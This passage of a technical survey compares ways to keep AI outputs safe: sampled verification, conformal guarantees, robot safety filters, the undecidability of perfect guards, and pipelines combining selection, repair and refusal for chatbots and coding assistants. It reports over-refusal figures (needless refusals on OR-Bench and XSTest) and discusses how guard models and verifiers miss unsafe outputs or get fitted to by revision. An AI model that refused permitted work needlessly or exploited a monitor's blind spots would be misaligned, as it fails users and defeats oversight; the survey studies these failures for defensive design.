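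When a learned verifier selects the output, the operator can estimate the remaining risk by carefully checking a sample of accepted outputs and counting the unsafe ones. If none of 299 is unsafe, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 outputs with no failures, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. The estimate applies only to the generator, the verifier and the kind of request that produced the sample.

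A safety filter for a robot offers a stronger form of guarantee, a proof that no violation can occur provided that its model and safe set are right. The two guarantees can be put on the same scale, because if the assumptions fail in a share $\eta$ of runs, the residual risk is at most $\eta$. For example, if people near an arm move faster than the assumed limit in one run out of 1,000, the risk from that cause is at most 0.1 per cent. The proof does not supply $\eta$, so someone has to measure it too. That may be easier than measuring $f$, because researchers can study hand speed without the robot and need not measure it again whenever the policy changes.

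The distinction blurs when the safe set comes from a neural network, which can mistake dangerous states for safe ones. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct such a set by sampling:

1. Draw $N$ random starting states from the region that the network calls safe.
2. Simulate the machine from each one, using the network's own safety controller.
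3. If any run fails, raise the network's threshold to the highest score among the failures, and repeat with the smaller region.
4. Stop when a whole batch of $N$ runs succeeds.

If the procedure stops, then with confidence $1-\beta$ at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining region is unsafe, provided that

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\right).$$

For $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$, each batch requires 75,683 runs. Lin and Bansal deliberately undertrained a network for a simulated car, and the procedure still finished in four rounds.

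The guarantee is now an error rate instead of a worst-case proof, and it measures the share of states with errors, not the share of runs that encounter them. The remaining errors may well lie close to the threshold, where projection tends to keep the machine, so the machine could visit the bad states much more often than one time in 1,000. The guarantee also depends on the simulator being accurate.

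### Statistical guarantees for selection and for repair

Conformal methods aim to guarantee that the error rate on new cases stays below a target, even though the verifier's score is fallible. They choose the score threshold using a calibration set, which consists of past cases with known outcomes. They don't require a theory of how the verifier works, but they do require new cases to resemble the old ones, in the sense that every ordering of the combined cases is equally likely.

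For selection, the most relevant guarantee is in *Conformal Alignment* (2024), which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad outputs among those accepted. The residual-risk formula gives the same quantity. Other guarantees sound similar but cover a different event. For example, *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) samples several answers to a question, filters out the doubtful ones and guarantees that at least one good answer usually remains. This may help a user who reads the whole list, but it would not protect a system that had to release one answer from it, since all but one of the answers can be wrong.

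Repair can have such a guarantee too. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that splits an answer into separate claims and deletes those whose uncertainty exceeds a calibrated threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a related method that replaces a claim with a vaguer one until the result is reliable enough. Both methods concern factual accuracy. Deleting doubtful claims works better for a biography than for a program, where a missing line can break everything after it.

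*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses one framework to compute an upper bound on safety risk for both approaches. The selection method is best-of-10. The repair method checks each claim as the model writes it, and backs up to rewrite any claim that a guard model flags. Under attack, the repair method had the lower risk and took about 7 seconds per answer, compared with more than 40 for best-of-10. But the paper defines an answer's risk as the guard model's estimate that it is unsafe. A poison recipe that the guard model scores as harmless therefore counts as nearly riskless, so the bound leaves out the unsafe answers that the guard model wrongly accepts, which are the source of the remaining risk. Having people label the calibration set would close this gap, but it would add expense.

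#### What calibration cannot do

A guarantee can also be impossible to meet without many refusals. If a share $\mu$ of drafts is unsafe and the operator wants at most a share $\alpha$ among those released, then even a perfect verifier must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the drafts. The reason is that the withheld drafts can at worst all be unsafe, which limits how much risk they can remove. With $\mu=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the minimum is 29 per cent. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends this calculation as a first step, before any calibration. Selection can replace a withheld draft with another one, and repair can lower $\mu$, so neither method has to turn every withheld draft into a refusal.

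Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and risk target on tasks such as extracting names from text. At strict targets, the most powerful of three statistical tests certified only 80. Changes in the data were a larger problem. When the method was calibrated on one dataset and used on another where the model made more errors than the target allowed, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Designers of safety systems should expect such changes, because attackers look for inputs unlike those in the calibration set.

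A robot can adjust its safety filter while it runs, because it soon observes how wrong its last prediction was. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses a learned predictor's recent errors to build a range of plausible outcomes, and the filter then assumes the worst one. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the point at which the filter takes over from the robot's policy. In the long run, the share of steps in which the policy's actions leave the robot below its safety margin stays within a chosen limit.

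Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and it has several limitations. At ten steps a second, a limit of 1 per cent would still allow an average of six bad steps a minute. With a starting error rate of 0.1 and an adjustment rate of 0.01, the general bound guarantees an average within one percentage point of the target only after 9,100 steps, or about 15 minutes. What counts as below the margin depends on a learned function, and the fallback policy that takes over is uncertified. The filter also relies on early violations to become more cautious, which may be acceptable for a delivery cart in an empty warehouse but not for a robot arm next to someone's face.

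### When a perfect guard can exist

Better verifiers would lower $f$, and for some policies they could reduce it to zero without rejecting anything safe. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a generator that can produce every finite string and a guard, meaning any program that decides whether to block an output. It proves that a guard can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm always correctly determines whether a string is forbidden.

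If an algorithm decides the policy, it can serve as a perfect guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, we can use it to decide whether any string satisfies the policy. We run the generator on prompts and random seeds in order until it produces that string, as it eventually must, and then check the guard's verdict. An undecidable policy therefore cannot have a perfect guard.

An algorithm can check any output against a list of banned phrases, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can judge every program correctly. For any program $e$, one can write another that runs $e$ in isolation and deletes the files if $e$ finishes. A perfect guard would therefore reveal whether $e$ ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Every guard for an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely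 many strings, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

As Amer and colleagues stress, the theorem implies very little about error rates in practice. Infinitely many strings can have a tiny total probability. For any distribution of outputs, some finite set has nearly all the probability, and a guard that passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else makes almost no mistakes. Such a guard exists even for an undecidable policy, although no general method can construct it. Real models also stop at a maximum length, so they have finitely many possible outputs, and a perfect guard exists in principle as an enormous lookup table. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of perfection, but $f$ still has to be measured.

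A guard with a low average error rate can still leave a serious risk from attackers. If one use in 1,000 is hostile and the attacker succeeds half the time, at least one use in 2,000 releases something forbidden, even when the guard errs once in a million on ordinary requests. Amer and colleagues therefore want policies based on meaning or effect to specify a tolerated error rate and the pattern of use and kind of adversary it applies to.

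Exact enforcement becomes possible again when the rule concerns actions instead of text. A monitor that checks every action of a running program, and can block each one before it happens, can perfectly enforce a ban on a listed set of actions. No guard can determine from a program's text whether it will ever delete a file, but a monitor can block the delete command. This favours checking an agent's actions as it takes them, as safety filters do. The approach works for payments and file deletions, but not for an email whose harm lies in its content, because the monitor would have to judge the text before letting the email be sent.

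## Using selection, repair and refusal together

An operator who has no perfect guard can still combine imperfect steps so that one catches what another misses. A typical pipeline samples several drafts and releases one that passes. If none passes, it repairs the draft that came closest, and if the repair fails too, it refuses. (A moving robot needs a recovery action at that point instead of a refusal.)

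Combining selection and repair can help because they fail for different reasons. Selection fails when the generator rarely writes an acceptable draft, while repair fails when the draft can't be fixed or the feedback is wrong. A fresh draft may avoid both of repair's problems. Suppose selection fails on 20 per cent of requests and repair on 30 per cent. If the failures are independent, both fail on only 6 per cent. But if repair fails on every request where selection fails, the pipeline still fails on 20 per cent.

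### Where each method fails

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, had the model Qwen3-235B write ten programs per task and its own tests. For selection, the model wrote the programs independently, and the system returned the one that did best across all the tests. For repair, the model wrote them one after another, given summaries of earlier test results, and the system returned the last. The combined method wrote the programs as in repair and chose among them as in selection. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

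| Tasks | Selection | Repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs using several software libraries | 35.4% | 33.1% | 36.2% |
| Quantum programming | 63.2% | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| LeetCode puzzles | 25.1% | 72.1% | 73.4% |

On the puzzles, the model's first program was right about 25 per cent of the time, so selection added almost nothing, while repair nearly tripled the success rate. Selection did better on quantum programming. The combined method was best on two sets of tasks and 2.4 points behind selection on the third, so it suits an operator who can't predict which method will work better on a task.

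Menet and colleagues argue that vague task descriptions limit repair, because test results show how a program behaves but not what the user wanted. LeetCode puzzles usually include examples of correct output, which makes feedback from tests more useful. The experiment measured correctness, and security flaws might not follow the same pattern.

### Projection by sampling

Robot safety filters can combine selection and projection in one control step. Exact projection needs a constraint that software can solve, such as a speed limit based on the distance to a wall. A neural network that scores actions for safety may not provide such a constraint, but a filter can use its scores to select from a list of actions.

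*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated robot arm. The filter takes its constraint in words, such as an instruction to avoid the wine bottle. As in ReGuard, a learned score $Q$ estimates how bad the worst moment after each action will be. Here, a network called the critic computes $Q$.

1. Score the policy's proposed action $a_0$. If $Q(a_0)$ is at least a threshold $\epsilon$, execute it.
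2. Otherwise, draw 100 copies of $a_0$ with random noise added. For block-stacking tasks, also draw 100 actions from a second policy trained only for safety.
3. Discard every action that scores below $\epsilon$.
4. Execute the remaining action closest to $a_0$.
5. If none remains, execute the safety policy's average action.

With $C$ for the set of sampled actions, steps 3 and 4 solve

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{a\in C}\ \|a-a_0\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(a)\ge\epsilon .$$

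This is filter-then-rank selection with closeness to the proposal as the quality score. It is also projection restricted to the actions in $C$.

The method has weaknesses of both selection and repair. Suppose a cart's policy proposes a speed of 1.0 metre per second and the safe limit is 0.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, there is only a 13 per cent chance that 100 draws will include a safe speed. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 12 of the 100 draws are safe.

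Suppose the critic also wrongly accepts speeds between 0.90 and 0.92, as in the earlier projection example. With the wider noise, ten draws include a speed in that range 15 per cent of the time, and 100 draws do so 79 per cent of the time. Whenever one appears, the filter chooses it, as exact projection would. More draws therefore make the error more likely to affect the output, as in selection.

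Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter on 50 scenes per task. One version received the exact positions of all objects, and the other worked from camera images.

| Task | Measure | No filter | Exact positions | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Runs with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block | Success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | Runs with a collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
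| Wiping a table | Dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks | Correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks | Success | 0% | 48% | 52% |

The unfiltered robot was set up to always reach for the wrong block, so the stacking results show that the filter can follow an instruction. The collision results are poor. On the wiping task with camera images, the robot still hit something in 72 per cent of runs and removed hardly any dirt. It often jittered in front of an obstacle, much like the deadlocks that occur with exact projection. When two obstacles were close together, steering away from one could drive the arm into the other.

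Executing the safety policy's action directly led to fewer collisions than sampling for an action close to the proposal in three of four comparisons, though some differences were small. Sampling usually preserved more task success. With camera images, the robot completed 52 per cent of its three-block stacks with sampling and 33 per cent without. The robot's control rate allowed 50 milliseconds per step. Direct execution took 43 milliseconds, but sampling took about 220, so the simulator had to pause until it finished, which a real arm could not do.

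### Correcting only the answers that look wrong

A chat system can also leave most outputs alone. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets a model answer first, then compares the answer with a score for how harmful the request looks. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a simple classifier scores the rest using the model's internal representation of the request. If that representation differs too much from the classifier's training data, RISA keeps the first answer.

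RISA corrects the two kinds of mistake differently. If the model answered a request that looks harmful, RISA replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. If the model refused a request that looks harmless, RISA prompts it again with added safety guidance. The fixed refusal always works once triggered, but the second attempt may be another refusal. If RISA detects a share $q$ of needless refusals and the new attempt succeeds with probability $\rho$, it corrects only a share $\rho q$ of all needless refusals.

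In practice $\rho$ can be low. RISA prompted Qwen3-4B for a new answer to 84 of 200 harmless but alarming-sounding requests from OR-Bench. In a version of RISA that made only this kind of correction, the refusal rate fell from 55 to 45 per cent, so only about 20 of the 84 refusals became answers.

Refusals of harmful requests rose by 12 to 44 percentage points across all nine combinations of three small models and three datasets. The largest rise, from 50 to 94 per cent, was for Llama-3.2-3B on the Do-Not-Answer dataset. That rise overstates the safety gain, because two judge models had rated an average of only 3 per cent of the original answers as unsafe. Most of the new refusals therefore replaced answers that were already harmless. RISA cannot detect this, since it scores the request and checks only whether the answer is a refusal. The HarmBench results are better evidence of safety. Unsafe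 answers from the same model fell from 29 to 2 per cent on that dataset.

Needless refusals fell for two of the three models on OR-Bench but rose by 3 to 10 points for all three on XSTest, another set of harmless requests. Accuracy on school mathematics did not change, and generation took at most 10 per cent longer.

### Merging a suggestion with the policy's own action

*EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) combines a verifier's suggestion with a robot policy's movement. EVE intervenes at most once per run, when the policy's successive plans differ greatly. A vision-language model then picks one of five movements sampled from the policy, and separately picks a recovery movement from a prepared list. EVE averages the two movements to get the suggested movement $z$.

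At each step of a diffusion policy's refinement of its movement $a$, EVE also pulls $a$ towards $z$, in proportion to $z-a$. The policy's own refinement keeps $a$ similar to the movements it was trained on.

On six household tasks, using both choices changed the success rate by between −0.4 and +2.2 percentage points. Each rate came from about 1,000 runs and had a standard error of 1.0 to 1.6 points, so even the largest gain could be due to chance. With the prepared movements alone, success on one task fell from 17.9 to 13.8 per cent. Success fell sharply when the suggestion completely replaced the policy's action. Ali and colleagues think this happened because the suggestion contained arbitrary values for joints that the prepared movements did not specify.

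These experiments did not measure safety, and merging two safe movements can produce an unsafe one. If the policy's movement passes a pillar on the left and the verifier's passes it on the right, their average hits the pillar. Guided refinement is less crude than averaging, but it does not check the merged movement, so a safety filter should still do so.

### Repairing before or after selection

*S\** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) writes 16 programs, revises each up to twice using the public tests that come with the task, and then selects one. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 47.4 per cent of problems with one attempt, 55.9 per cent with a majority vote among 16 programs, 59.5 per cent by repairing a single program, and 70.1 per cent by combining repair and selection. Extra computing explains some of the gain, because the combined method could write up to 48 programs per problem,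 counting revisions.

Repairing first makes selection harder because many of the revised programs pass the public tests, whether or not they are correct. Li and colleagues therefore had a model write new inputs designed to make two programs behave differently, ran both programs, and used the results to choose between them. Averaged over four models, this solved 57.5 per cent of problems, compared with 53.8 per cent when the system chose at random among programs that passed the public tests. They ran each experiment only once.

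Ranking repaired programs with the verifier that guided the repairs could do more harm when the goal is safety. Suppose a static analyzer reports flaws to the reviser and then ranks the revised programs by number of warnings, fewest first. A safe program with one false warning would rank below a revised program whose real flaw the analyzer can no longer detect.

Selecting first avoids repairing every draft, but the repair changes the selected program and may break something, so the system has to repeat every test. RISA shows this risk on a small scale, because it releases any second answer that isn't empty. On HarmBench, it wrongly prompted Llama-3.2-3B to reconsider two correct refusals. The model refused 98 per cent of the harmful requests with this step and 99 per cent without it.

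### Which steps need a separate verifier

No experiment compares these arrangements for safety at equal cost, so what follows is an argument from the results on selection and repair.

The same verifier can reject drafts and supply the feedback for repair. Its false alarms waste some effort, and the flaws it misses pass to the next step. A separate verifier should check the output before release, because revision may have adapted the output to the first verifier's mistakes. This final check should also be of a different kind. For example, if the first verifier is a static analyzer, the final check could be an attempted attack.

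*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to write new tests after a repair. In its example, a program calculates how strong street lamps must be to light a whole road but ignores the stretch before the first lamp. It still passes all the public tests. A model that reads the program can notice the omission and write a test with every lamp at the far end. Tang and colleagues treat such tests as hints, because the model may get the expected result wrong. A release check can avoid this problem by using attacks whose success a fixed rule can confirm, as FALCON does.

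*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (Ouyang and Chen, 2026) describes another independent signal. Its system automatically generates inputs and groups programs by how they behave, without existing tests or further model calls. This could reveal an unusual flaw in one draft, but if most drafts share a flaw, choosing the most common behaviour would favour the flawed drafts.

When the operator doesn't know whether the quality score favors safe or unsafe outputs, choosing at random among the accepted outputs is safer than ranking them, because of safety hacking. A robot with an exact safe set doesn't need a second verifier for the constraint that set represents, but the filter has to run last because a later change could undo its correction.

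The fallback also needs to be safe. *SynthFix* (2026) samples 16 repairs for a software flaw, discards those that fail its checks and ranks the rest, but if none passes, it still returns the model's default repair. That may help a programmer who will review the patch, but it would be a poor rule for software that installs patches automatically.

### A coding assistant, from drafts to release

Suppose a programmer asks for the function that looks up a bank balance by customer name. The following pipeline applies the argument above.

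1. The operator prepares tests of what the function should do and two sets of security checks. The model may see reports from the first set, which includes a static analyzer and some known attacks. The second set consists of new attacks on the finished program, and the model never sees their results.
2. The model writes four drafts independently. Two paste the customer's name into the database command, one uses a placeholder but forgets to check the user's permission, and one doesn't run.
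3. The assistant runs the tests and the first set of security checks on every draft. If any had passed, it would choose one of those at random and go to step 5.
4. Since none passed, it takes the draft with the placeholder and gives the model a record of an attack that read another customer's balance. The model may revise the draft twice. Each revision has to pass the tests and the first security checks, and the placeholder has to remain.
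5. The assistant runs the second set of checks on the finished program, whether or not the model revised it.
6. If the program passes, the assistant releases it. Otherwise, it releases no code and tells the programmer that it couldn't produce a secure version.

The assistant does not send the failures from step 5 back to the model, because the final check would then become another source of feedback for the model to fit.

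Some invented figures show how much the final check matters. Suppose 30 per cent of drafts are sound, and the first checks pass 95 per cent of sound drafts and 20 per cent of flawed ones. When all four drafts fail these checks, repair produces a sound program 60 per cent of the time. The first checks still pass 95 per cent of sound programs after repair, but they now pass 40 per cent of flawed ones because the model has seen their reports. Out of 1,000 requests, about 970 produce a program that reaches step 5, and 311 of those programs are flawed. The final checks in the last two rows of the table pass 95 per cent of sound programs.

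| Final check | Programs released | Flawed share of releases | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first checks again | 970 | 32% | 30 |
| New check, passes 60% of the flawed programs | 813 | 23% | 187 |
| New check, passes 20% of the flawed programs | 689 | 9% | 311 |

Repeating the first checks achieves nothing if they always give the same result for the same program. A separate check is more useful when it shares fewer of their mistakes. Even with the best check in the table, the system refuses nearly a third of requests, including 33 for which the program was sound. Trying another draft after a refusal would recover some of those requests, but the operator should limit the number of attempts, as with rejection sampling.
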